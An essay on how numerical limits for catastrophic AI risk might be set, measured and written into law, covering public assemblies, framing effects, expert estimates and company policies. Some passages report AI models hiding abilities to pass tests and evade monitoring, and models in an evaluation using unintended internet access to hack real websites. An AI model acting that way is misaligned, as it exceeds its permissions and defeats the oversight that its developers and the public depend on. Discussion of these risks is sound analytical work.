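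The score of −0.02 was for a statement about judging people's preferences by the risks they seem to accept when they drive or do other ordinary things, which is Starr's method. None of the 98 statements covered a limit that members of the public choose after hearing the evidence. The closest results concern who should give advice. Input from academic and research institutions scored 1.43, input from the people most affected by the risks scored 1.04, and input from the public scored 0.66. In an extinction, the public and the people most affected would be the same, so the experts may have been thinking of narrower harms when they scored the two differently. Some experts warned that the public often lacks the technical knowledge to contribute much.

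### Ways to involve the public

A legislature could write a limit into law, or order a regulator to set one and explain it. Legislators can bind companies, and voters can remove legislators who choose badly. But legislatures produced much of the inconsistency in existing limits by passing safety laws one at a time, often under pressure from lobbyists. They could avoid some of this inconsistency by covering AI and other hazards in a single law, though lobbyists would still try to influence it.

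In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose people at random, usually so that the group resembles the population. Members hear from experts who disagree, discuss the evidence over several meetings and vote on recommendations. Ireland held an assembly on abortion before its 2018 referendum. Lobbyists have less influence over members because they need no campaign money and never stand for re-election. But whoever chooses the experts has a lot of influence, and the recommendations aren't binding unless a legislature or a referendum adopts them.

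A stakeholder panel gives seats to governments, companies, researchers, campaign groups and people at risk. Its members would know more about AI than a random group, but the companies would be helping to set their own limit. In the expert survey, the statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set scored 1.54, the second-highest score.

A structured survey can reach thousands of people cheaply, but gives them little chance to learn or to hear other people's arguments.

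A 2024 consultation on AI thresholds shows how hard it can be to reach the general public. The consultation, held on the OECD's AI website, was open to anyone. Schuett and colleagues report that 45 people took part, including the prominent AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and at least two others who had also answered the expert survey. Twelve participants stressed the need for expert assessment in setting thresholds, and eight stressed the need for public consultation. The organisers asked about methods and requirements, but not about how much risk people would accept.

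People who choose to attend a discussion can also hold unusual views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard University gave a median estimate of between 40% and 60% for the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment from AI. The median among AI researchers in a 2023 survey was 5%. The questions differed in wording and timing, but an assembly of volunteers from that audience would clearly not have represented AI researchers, and probably not the public either. Random selection reduces this problem, although people who accept an invitation may still differ from those who decline.

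Levy and Perl propose that an authority set the failure rate and engineers test for it. This partly answers the worry about technical knowledge, because members of the public could help choose the rate without knowing how to test a model. Levy and Perl want the authority to publish the rate and its justification so that the people affected can challenge both. They leave open how the authority should decide, and in their example, an automatic braking system for cars, they adopt aviation's figure of one in a billion per hour. Their tests also cover only a model's own errors, so a certificate would not limit the risk that terrorists misuse the model.

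### Likely and acceptable risks

To set a limit, organisers must ask people what chance of catastrophe they would accept. Pollsters more often ask how likely people think a catastrophe is, but someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity may be willing to accept only a 1-in-a-million chance.

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% of 3,008 registered American voters polled thought human extinction because of AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. These results don't show that voters accept the risk, despite the title's claim that they don't care. A voter may be more worried about paying the rent, or may doubt that any politician can do much about AI.

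Experts' forecasts also don't settle how much risk is acceptable. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if nothing changed, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Even with practical safeguards, five risks stayed above 10%. A regulator can't call these risks too high without a limit to compare them with.

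Studies of how much AI risk people would accept appear to be rare. The University of Queensland (2026) reported a survey of Australians that addresses the question indirectly. When asked to choose, 72% wanted the government to put managing risks ahead of driving innovation, and 74% worried more about too little regulation than too much. Only 23% trusted technology companies to ensure that AI was safe. These results support taking the job of setting the limit away from companies, but someone who puts safety first could still choose a limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a billion.

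A more useful survey would describe the harm, the period, the benefits and the safer alternatives. For example, an interviewer could ask whether people would approve a system that halved deaths from cancer but had a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone over its lifetime. If someone approved it at that risk but refused it at 1 in 10,000, their limit would lie between the two. Respondents would not have to put a price on a life, which many people object to doing.

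The organisers would then have to combine the answers. Suppose five people would accept risks of at most 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1 million, 1 in 10 million and zero. The median is 1 in 1 million, but the average is about 1 in 500, because the most tolerant person's answer outweighs all the others. If everyone had a veto, the limit would be zero. The median is the most natural choice for a majority vote, but it would expose two of the five to more risk than they would accept.

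### Answers that depend on the question

People's answers can change with the way organisers describe a risk. A 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of extinction sounds small, but it means 80,000 expected deaths a year. Some people would probably accept the risk if they heard the first description and reject it if they heard the second.

The choice of questions can matter too. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich refused to take part in a large survey of AI researchers because he thought many of its questions assumed the perspective of people who fear an AI apocalypse. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argued that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence.

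*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The test measured what might move people to act, not what they would tolerate. Still, it suggests that, even though extinction would also kill children, people could become stricter about AI if a discussion began with children's use of chatbots than if it began with extinction.

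Organisers can reduce these effects by stating each risk as both a probability and a number of expected deaths, and by letting supporters and critics of AI check the wording. They can also randomly assign groups to different versions and publish the results for each version. If the median limit moved from 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 when the wording changed, a legislature would know not to treat either figure as precise.

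### Judgements made one at a time

Even people who answer each question carefully can produce limits that make little sense together. *Predictably Incoherent Judgments* (Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues, 2001) studied this problem in legal punishments by asking 1,035 people eligible for jury service in Texas to judge cases in which a company had behaved badly. Some cases involved physical injury, such as a child who needed hospital treatment after a childproof cap failed. Others involved financial harm, such as a firm selling repainted cars as new.

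Each participant judged an injury case or a financial case alone, then judged a case of the other kind in comparison with it. The median punitive award for injury, averaged over three cases, was $1 million when people judged the cases alone and $2.25 million when people compared them with financial cases. Awards in the financial cases did not change significantly.

Sunstein and colleagues explain that people judge a case against others of the same kind. Most people would call an eagle large and a cabin small, because they compare the eagle with other birds and the cabin with other buildings. Similarly, they judge a fraud against other frauds, and only notice that injuring a child is worse when they see the two cases together.

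Sunstein and colleagues found a similar pattern in fines set by the US government. The maximum fine for a serious breach of workplace safety rules was $7,000, while the maximum for illegally importing a wild bird was $25,000. Worse offences generally brought higher fines within each law, but lawmakers had apparently never compared fines across laws. They suggest that a lack of such comparisons also helps explain why government spending per life saved varies so much.

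Anger at wrongdoing plays a larger part in punishing a company than in setting a risk limit. But judgments about an AI limit may be especially likely to depend on what people compare AI with, because AI has no settled category. A 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe might seem remarkably safe to people who compare AI with other software and appalling to people who compare it with nuclear weapons.

Sunstein and colleagues also found that people agree much more about the order of cases than about numbers. In an earlier study of injuries from faulty products, people ranked the cases in much the same way regardless of wealth, age or ethnic group, but they had no shared sense of how many dollars a given degree of outrage deserved. Discussion tended to raise awards but did not make them consistent. Different mock juries sometimes gave awards for the same case that differed by a factor of 100 or more.

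### Comparing several hazards at once

An assembly might do better if it considered AI alongside nuclear plants, dams, chemical works and laboratories that study dangerous viruses. Its members would then notice if they were about to accept a higher risk of extinction from AI than of a dam bursting.

Sunstein and colleagues rejected a similar idea for juries because jurors could not study every kind of case, any small selection would be arbitrary, and lawyers could choose comparisons that pushed the award up or down. An assembly could study more cases, since it could spend months on a single decision. But each side could still push for comparisons that helped it. A company would want its system compared with cars, and its critics would want it compared with nuclear war. The organisers could let both sides choose some of the hazards, and give different groups different sets.

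Comparing the hazards would help members rank them, but they would still have to turn the ranking into numbers. Psychologists face the same difficulty when they ask people to rate the brightness of lights. One person may rate two lights 10 and 2, while another rates them 40 and 8. Both think the first light is five times as bright as the second, but they use different scales. Experimenters usually prevent this by assigning a number to one light and asking people to rate the others against it.

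Suppose two assemblies agree that the limit on extinction from AI should be 1,000 times stricter than the limit on an industrial accident with 50 deaths. One thinks the accident is tolerable at 1 in 1,000 a year, and the other at 1 in 100,000. Their AI limits are then 1 in 1 million and 1 in 100 million. If the organisers tell both to start from HSE's figure of 1 in 5,000, both arrive at 1 in 5 million.

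The drawback of that agreement is that both answers now depend on one of the existing limits the assemblies were supposed to replace. Assembly members could reject HSE's figure as too lax or too strict, but they would need another reference point.

Organisers could test how much the reference point matters by varying it between assemblies. If assemblies that started from 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 reached similar AI limits, their reasoning would have mattered more than the starting figure. If their limits were still 100 times apart, the result would mostly reflect the organisers' choice of reference point.

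Members would also have to decide how quickly a limit should tighten as the number of deaths rises. According to Koessler and colleagues, the Dutch nuclear regulator allows a yearly chance of 10⁻⁵ ÷ N² for an accident that kills 10 × N people. The limit is therefore 1 in 100,000 for ten deaths and 1 in 10 million for 100, which is 100 times stricter for ten times the deaths. Dividing by N instead would make it only ten times stricter. For 8 billion deaths, which is far beyond its intended use, the Dutch formula gives about 1.6 × 10⁻²³ a year, whereas dividing by N gives about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴. An assembly could debate whether one accident with 100 deaths is worse than ten accidents with ten deaths each, but applying its answer to extinction would be risky unless members were also asked about extinction directly.

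Sunstein and colleagues proposed a less ambitious remedy, a "coherence commission" that compares decisions across government and corrects the worst anomalies. They thought people would more easily agree that a particular result was absurd than agree on a complete and consistent system. They also doubted that people have consistent moral intuitions that such a system could express. For AI, a commission could publish the proposed limit beside those for other hazards and ask the legislature to explain any large difference. The legislature would still make the final decision, but it would have to see the comparison first.

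### People without a vote

A national decision leaves out most of the people whom an AI catastrophe could kill. National limits can also differ widely. According to figures cited by Koessler and colleagues, the yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people becomes unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, and at 1 in a billion for tunnels and fixed installations in Switzerland. The activities differ, but a 100,000-fold gap suggests that two democracies could also choose very different limits for AI.

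If one country's voters chose 1 in a million and another's chose 1 in 10,000, developers could move to the second country. People in the first would then face a risk they had voted to forbid. The experts in the 2024 survey favoured setting thresholds in similar ways across countries (1.14) and taking advice from intergovernmental organisations (1.19). But two-thirds of those who gave their location lived in the United States, Britain, France or Canada, so the survey is weak evidence of what people elsewhere want.

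A global assembly could represent the people at risk more fairly. If organisers chose 100 members at random from the world's population, about four would be American. But no government would have to obey the assembly. The countries where the leading developers work could agree by treaty to adopt its limit, though they might refuse if the limit threatened their own companies.

Even a global assembly could not include people who are not yet born. Organisers could appoint some members to argue on their behalf, but those members would have to guess what future people would want, and they would share other living people's interest in getting AI's benefits soon.

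## Whether AI risk can be measured well enough for a limit to bind

A limit on AI risk has no effect unless somebody can tell whether a system exceeds it. Police can enforce a speed limit because they can measure a car's speed to within a mile or two an hour, but researchers' estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity range from almost zero to 99%. Some critics conclude that policymakers should not use these estimates, while others think the uncertainty is a reason to be strict.

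### Errors in the reasoning

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argued that a very low risk estimate is only as good as the reasoning behind it. If scientists calculate that an experiment has a 1 in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe, they have really calculated the chance of a catastrophe if their argument is sound. They may have relied on a wrong theory, left something out of their model or made a mistake in the arithmetic. The full probability is:

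P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X means that the catastrophe happens, A means that the argument is sound, and P(X | A) is the probability of X if A is true. Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a catastrophe would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it were. The two parts of the formula are then:

- Sound argument: 1 in a billion × 0.999 = about 1 in a billion
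- Flawed argument: 1 in 1,000 × 1 in 1,000 = 1 in a million

The total is just over 1 in a million, a thousand times the scientists' figure. A more detailed calculation would not help. Even if the scientists revised their own figure to 1 in a trillion, the total would still be about 1 in a million.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is optimistic by the standards of published science. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on getting them right. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had left the contribution of lithium-7 out of their model, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

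The safety argument for the Brookhaven collider also had a flaw, which nobody noticed until the machine had run for five years. It relied on the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but nobody would have been alive to observe the Earth's destruction. The corrected bound on the risk was still tiny, so the argument's conclusion held despite the flaw.

Ord and colleagues accept that, for most risks, a flaw could just as easily mean the risk is lower than the scientists thought. But when an estimate is as low as 1 in a billion, almost any other value is higher. The same possibility of error hardly matters for an estimate of 10%, which it might raise only to 10.001%.

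Another objection is that the argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to end in disaster. They also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that their method was wrong, the risk in the example would be about 1 in 10 million, still 100 times the scientists' figure.

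### Limits that would work as bans

Russell's stricter limit on extinction risk is 1 in a billion a year, and Kent's is 10⁻¹⁵. With the numbers in the example, no single argument could show that a system met either of them. A developer would need several independent arguments, each of which would hold even if the others failed. If every argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening when they all are, the results are:

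| Independent arguments | Lowest risk they can establish |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million |
| 2 | 1 in a billion |
| 3 | 1 in a trillion |
| 4 | 10⁻¹⁵ |

Physicists came close to this when they considered whether the collider at CERN could create a dangerous black hole. They gave three arguments, each meant to hold if the previous one failed. The last was that some dense stars have survived far longer than they could have if cosmic rays produced such black holes.

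Arguments about AI are harder to keep independent. A model that could hide its abilities might pass its safety tests and evade the company's monitoring, so two arguments would fail for the same reason. A failed argument is also likely to be more dangerous than in the example. Suppose there is a 10% chance of catastrophe if the safety argument for a very capable system is wrong. To meet ONR's limit of 1 in 100,000, the developer would then need an argument with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong.

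Limits of 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻¹⁵ would therefore work as bans on any system that had a plausible way of causing a catastrophe, however safe it really was. A legislature that wants a ban can impose one openly, and its members can then debate what people would lose. If the regulator instead had to prove that a system exceeded the limit, the same limits might not block any system, because the company could dispute every guess in the formula.

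Aviation can use a figure of 1 in a billion because engineers can combine the failure rates of tested parts, and airlines fly enough hours for accidents to expose a badly wrong estimate. Ord and colleagues recommend this kind of check for other risks. If a model of a catastrophe also predicts how often smaller accidents will happen, people can compare those predictions with experience.

### Current estimates of catastrophe

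The usual reference point is a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers for the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 who answered, the median was 5%, but a minority who gave very high figures pulled the mean up to 16.2%. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), between 37.8% and 51.4% of the researchers surveyed gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

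The survey is now old, but researchers were still using it for comparison in November 2026. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the same question. The models' answer of about 10% is weak evidence about the true risk, since they learned from human writing and many learned from the same texts.

Most of the newer human estimates come from individuals. *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) reports one from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (CBS News, 2026) reports that a colleague had resigned over similar concerns. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites two higher figures, from Geoffrey Irving and Marcus Williams. *An International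 Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Yoshua Bengio and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) attributes the lowest and highest figures to the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, respectively.

| Source of the estimate | Chance | Outcome | Period or condition |
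|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Effectively zero | Existential catastrophe | None given |
| Researchers in 2023 (median) | 5% | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None given |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Over 10% | Death of all humans | Next ten years |
| Amodei | 10% to 25% | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | None given |
| Bengio, 2023 | 20% | "Catastrophic" outcome | None given |
| Irving | About 50% | Extinction | None given |
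| Williams, 2026 | 70% | Extinction | Three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Yampolskiy | 99% | Existential catastrophe | None given |

Even the median of 5%, spread over a century, is about 1 in 2,000 a year, which is 50 times ONR's upper limit for large nuclear accidents. A regulator that adopted ONR's figure would only have to decide whether LeCun was right, because Bengio and Irving both put the risk far above the limit.

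These figures change easily, though. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the Harvard audience's median answer rose to between 60% and 80% after an hour-long event at which the head of MIRI argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them.

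Estimates like these also cover all future AI, whereas a regulator usually has to judge one company's next model. A researcher can believe without contradiction that today's models are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe and that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years. A limit on individual systems therefore requires an estimate of each system's risk.

### Why informed people disagree

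Some of the disagreement arises because people are answering different questions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that people use "doom" for extinction, permanent disempowerment or other existential catastrophes, and make different assumptions about how AI will develop, how hard it is to control and how institutions will respond. Williams gives 70% on the assumption that there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Someone who expects governments to act could otherwise agree with him and still give a much lower figure.

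Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found two broad outlooks. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, and others saw future AI as an agent that people may not be able to control. Those with the first outlook tended to agree that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics gave this statement an average of 2.9 and safety researchers 1.3.

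The least worried experts were also the least familiar with research on AI safety. Among all participants, 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Not knowing this argument might lead people to underestimate the risk. But people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers, and the most worried participants knew slightly less about practical machine learning. The results are tentative because only about a tenth of those invited took part, and safety researchers made up 9% of the sample.

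Forecasters and subject experts may also begin their estimates in different ways. A forecaster who begins with how often similar events have happened will start very low, because no technology has ever wiped out humanity. An expert who begins with how an AI system could escape control may start much higher. The expert can fairly object that the historical record includes no machines more capable than people. The forecaster can reply that the expert may have imagined a vivid story without noticing how many steps have to go wrong. They can't settle the dispute in the usual way, by counting outcomes, because they can't wait for several AI catastrophes to happen.

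### Building an estimate from scenarios

In other safety-critical industries, analysts map the steps by which a hazard could cause harm and then estimate the likelihood and severity of each path, rather than simply asking experts for one overall number. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe this method in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. All five industries they studied (nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations) combine such estimates with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events.

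An invented example shows how the method might work for a biological attack with an AI model's help. Analysts might estimate that in any year:

1. a capable group has a 1 in 10 chance of trying;
2. if it tries, it has a 1 in 10 chance of getting past the model's safeguards;
3. if it gets past them, it has a 1 in 20 chance of making a dangerous agent;
4. if it makes one, it has a 1 in 5 chance of releasing it effectively.

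Multiplying these figures gives a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000. If each could be three times too high or too low, the risk could be anywhere from about 1 in 120 to 1 in 810,000. The extremes are unlikely because errors will often partly cancel out, but a limit of 1 in 100,000 falls well inside the range.

The steps also affect one another. A group clever enough to defeat the safeguards is probably better than average at biology. If its chance of making the agent is 1 in 4 instead of 1 in 20, the overall probability rises to 1 in 2,000. Touzet and colleagues find that published work on AI risk tends to overlook such dependencies.

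They also find that AI developers have produced only parts of this kind of estimate. Most published attempts measure what a model can do, which would help with the third step of the example but not with estimating how many groups will try. Touzet and colleagues therefore call capability scores inputs to a risk model rather than its output. Published scenarios usually cover one area, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and seldom follow the whole path from hazard to harm. Firm guarantees are also harder to give for AI than for reactors, because engineers know what each part of a reactor is for, whereas developers train an AI model on data and cannot fully explain how it works.

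### Anthropic's risk report and METR's reviews

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) goes beyond reporting test scores in its section on misalignment, the danger that models will act against their developers' intentions. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company divided this danger into problems it knew about and two kinds it might have missed. For each, it considered the probability of the problem, the expected harm and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent.

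That is the structure of a numerical estimate, but Anthropic rated its claims in words such as "unlikely", "low" and "somewhat likely", which are hard to compare with a limit. If one reader takes "unlikely" to mean 10% and another takes it to mean 1%, their answers differ by a factor of 1,000 once they multiply three such probabilities.

Anthropic's claims implied that the overall risk was very low, but the company rated it "low" instead because of the uncertainty. This is similar to the correction that Ord and colleagues recommend, but expressed in words. But the claims were not independent. Anthropic acknowledged that many would fail if its models were better at hiding harmful behaviour than it believed. Mowshowitz also doubts that the company would notice a serious problem. In one evaluation, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents,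 and Anthropic found out only through a later review.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers another part of the August report, on the danger of AI automating research. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, saw a private version of the report and other unpublished data. In November METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

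In May, METR (2026) reviewed the corresponding part of Anthropic's February report, which concluded that the risk was very low. Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too crudely worded to provide much evidence. The company had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but would probably have rejected it on the report's evidence alone. The conclusion was probably right, but a regulator can't count on that each time a company's argument is inadequate.

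Better access does not remove the uncertainty. Anthropic shared extensive internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main result was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If a rule took effect when the pace of progress doubled, that range would not show whether the rule applied. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders could not check the reasoning. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

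The measurements may become less reliable as the systems become more powerful. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. This is a problem even for capability thresholds, which companies use partly because abilities seem easier to measure than risks.

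### Whether unreliable numbers should guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can price the risk of car accidents because millions have happened, and astronomers can predict an asteroid's path from well-tested physics. Nobody has past cases or a tested theory for calculating the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Gold adds that a senior researcher's number can mislead the public. Most people who hear "10%" from Anthropic's head of alignment science will assume it is an expert estimate, but no field has a record of predicting such events.

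This is a good reason not to treat 10% as a measurement, or to base a law on the difference between 5% and 16%. But it is an equally good reason to doubt low figures. A company that puts the risk at 1 in a million has no better record than Hubinger, so it can't reject his estimate as guesswork and then rely on its own. *The AI Risk Spectrum* accepts that nobody knows an objective probability, but argues that experts' judgements can still help governments set priorities.

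Uncertainty can also be a reason for strictness. Suppose a regulator is 99% confident that a system poses almost no risk, but thinks there is a 1% chance that the pessimists are right and the risk is 10%. The average risk is then about 1 in 1,000, which is 100 times ONR's limit of 1 in 100,000. To meet that limit, the regulator would have to give the pessimists less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. Few people could justify that much confidence when researchers disagree so widely.

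As with precautionary rules, a regulator should give little weight to a high estimate that comes without a plausible account of how the catastrophe would happen. Averaging can also lower an estimate, since someone inclined to believe 99% should give some weight to LeCun's much lower estimate. But most of the proposed limits are so low that uncertainty will push an estimate above them far more often than below them. Uncertainty therefore usually favours strictness when the limit is 1 in 100,000, but may not when the limit is a break-even risk of several percent.

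### Which bases need a good estimate

The seven proposed bases for a limit depend on measurement to very different degrees:

| Basis | What someone has to estimate | Whether the estimate must be good |
|---|---|---|
| Equal cost per life saved | How much each safeguard reduces the risk | Yes |
| Strictest existing regime | The total yearly risk | Only if the risk may be close to the limit |
| Duties to future generations | The total risk, if the limit is a number | No estimate could show a risk as low as 10⁻²⁰ |
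| Decision analysis | The total risk and the benefits | Yes, unless the risk is far from the break-even level |
| Precautionary ceiling | Whether a catastrophe is a realistic possibility | Not to impose the ceiling, but perhaps to lift it |
| Reasonable practicability | How much the next safeguard reduces the risk | Only if the safeguard is expensive |
| Public deliberation | The total risk, once people have chosen a limit | Not to choose the limit, but often to enforce it |

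A limit based on equal cost per life saved needs the most precise risk estimates, because halving the estimated number of deaths a safeguard prevents can reverse the decision. Decision analysis is also sensitive to the risk estimate. Jones calculates break-even risks of 1.9% to 7.1% for an AI system that brings only wealth, and experts' estimates fall on both sides of that range, so the recommendation depends on which expert an analyst believes.

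A duty to take reasonably practicable precautions needs much less precise risk estimates than a limit does, because cheap safeguards, such as protecting a dangerous model from theft, are worth their cost across a wide range of estimates. A rule that requires developers to prove safety works without an estimate until a developer offers a convincing argument. The regulator then has to judge how likely that argument is to be flawed.

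## What AI laws and company policies use now

Lawmakers and AI companies have mostly avoided the problem of measuring catastrophic risk because they haven't set a numerical limit on it. The main laws and company policies instead describe the risk they accept in words such as "acceptable", and usually leave each developer to decide what those words mean.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires companies to reduce the remaining risk from high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to a level "judged to be acceptable". Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons. They can show that they comply by signing the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

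Under Commitment 4 of the code (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), companies specify their own "systemic risk acceptance criteria" and use them to decide whether to develop, release or use a model. Commitment 5 requires safeguards that make the risks acceptable, again by the company's own criteria.

Companies must choose their criteria in advance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the criteria must be measurable and refer to a model's capabilities, and that a company can't loosen them just before a release. Choosing in advance reduces the danger of motivated reasoning that Koessler and colleagues described, but a company can still set a lax level at the start. One signatory could accept a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe and another only 1 in a million, unless the EU's AI Office, which receives their safety frameworks, objected.

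### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage. Unlike HSE's criterion for industrial accidents of about that size, the definition gives no frequency above which the risk is intolerable.

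California and New York both require large developers to publish frameworks that explain how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Developers may choose the thresholds themselves, and they have some freedom to decide which risks count. In Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the lawyer Michael Borgia said that the words "foreseeable" and "material" in the proposed New York amendment let companies exclude risks they can plausibly call unforeseeable or immaterial. A company might leave out loss of control, for example, if it considered that risk too speculative.

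New York came closer to setting a limit. The first version of its law, the RAISE Act, banned large developers from releasing a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The legal news site JD Supra observed that regulators or courts would have to define "unreasonable". In negligence cases, American courts often call a risk unreasonable if a precaution would have cost less than the expected harm it prevented. Under that test, the ban would have resembled the British duty to do what is reasonably practicable, but without that duty's bias towards safety.

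The ban never took effect. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that legislators removed it, along with a yearly independent audit. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it applies from 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Neither New York's law nor California's now forbids a company from releasing a model because its risk is too high.

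### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they act as their developers intend.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
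- An external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

None of these layers, as Mascellino describes them, includes a level of risk at which a company must stop. An auditor could correctly report that every control was working even if the model had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe.

On 3 December the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year and to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The standards apply to controls such as those meant to prevent models from accessing computer systems unexpectedly. A company could include a maximum level of risk in its standards, but the published commitments don't require one. Stan (2026) adds in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors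 to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### What company policies accept

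Because the laws leave the level of risk to developers, the companies' own safety policies matter more. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of these policies on 65 criteria for SaferAI, a research organisation. The industry's own account is the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from a group whose members include the four companies below. The table summarises what the two reports quote from policies in use in 2025:

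| Company | Harm the policy aims to prevent | Remaining risk the company accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Catastrophic harm" | Risk below "acceptable levels" |
| OpenAI | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars | Risk that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", which it does not define | No stated criteria for misalignment |
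| Meta | A list of catastrophic outcomes, such as large-scale automated fraud | "Moderate" risk, which it does not define |

None of these policies clearly relies on any of the seven proposed bases for a limit. OpenAI's wording is closest to reasonable practicability, but it has no test for when further safeguards would cost too much. Meta's list of outcomes it "must strive to prevent" sounds like a precautionary ceiling, but Meta commits to stopping development only if its model would "uniquely enable" one of them. The ceiling may therefore not apply if another company's model could do the same.

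In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause even if other developers did not, and published its reasons at length. Its August 2026 risk report still rated the danger of misalignment only as "low".

Stelling and colleagues wanted companies to state a risk tolerance as a probability and a severity of harm. Nine of the 12 companies scored below 10% on defining one, while Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%. xAI said it wanted to prevent misuse that causes more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage, but it gave no probability. A company could use xAI's wording whether it would accept a 1 in 100 chance of such harm or only a 1 in a million chance.

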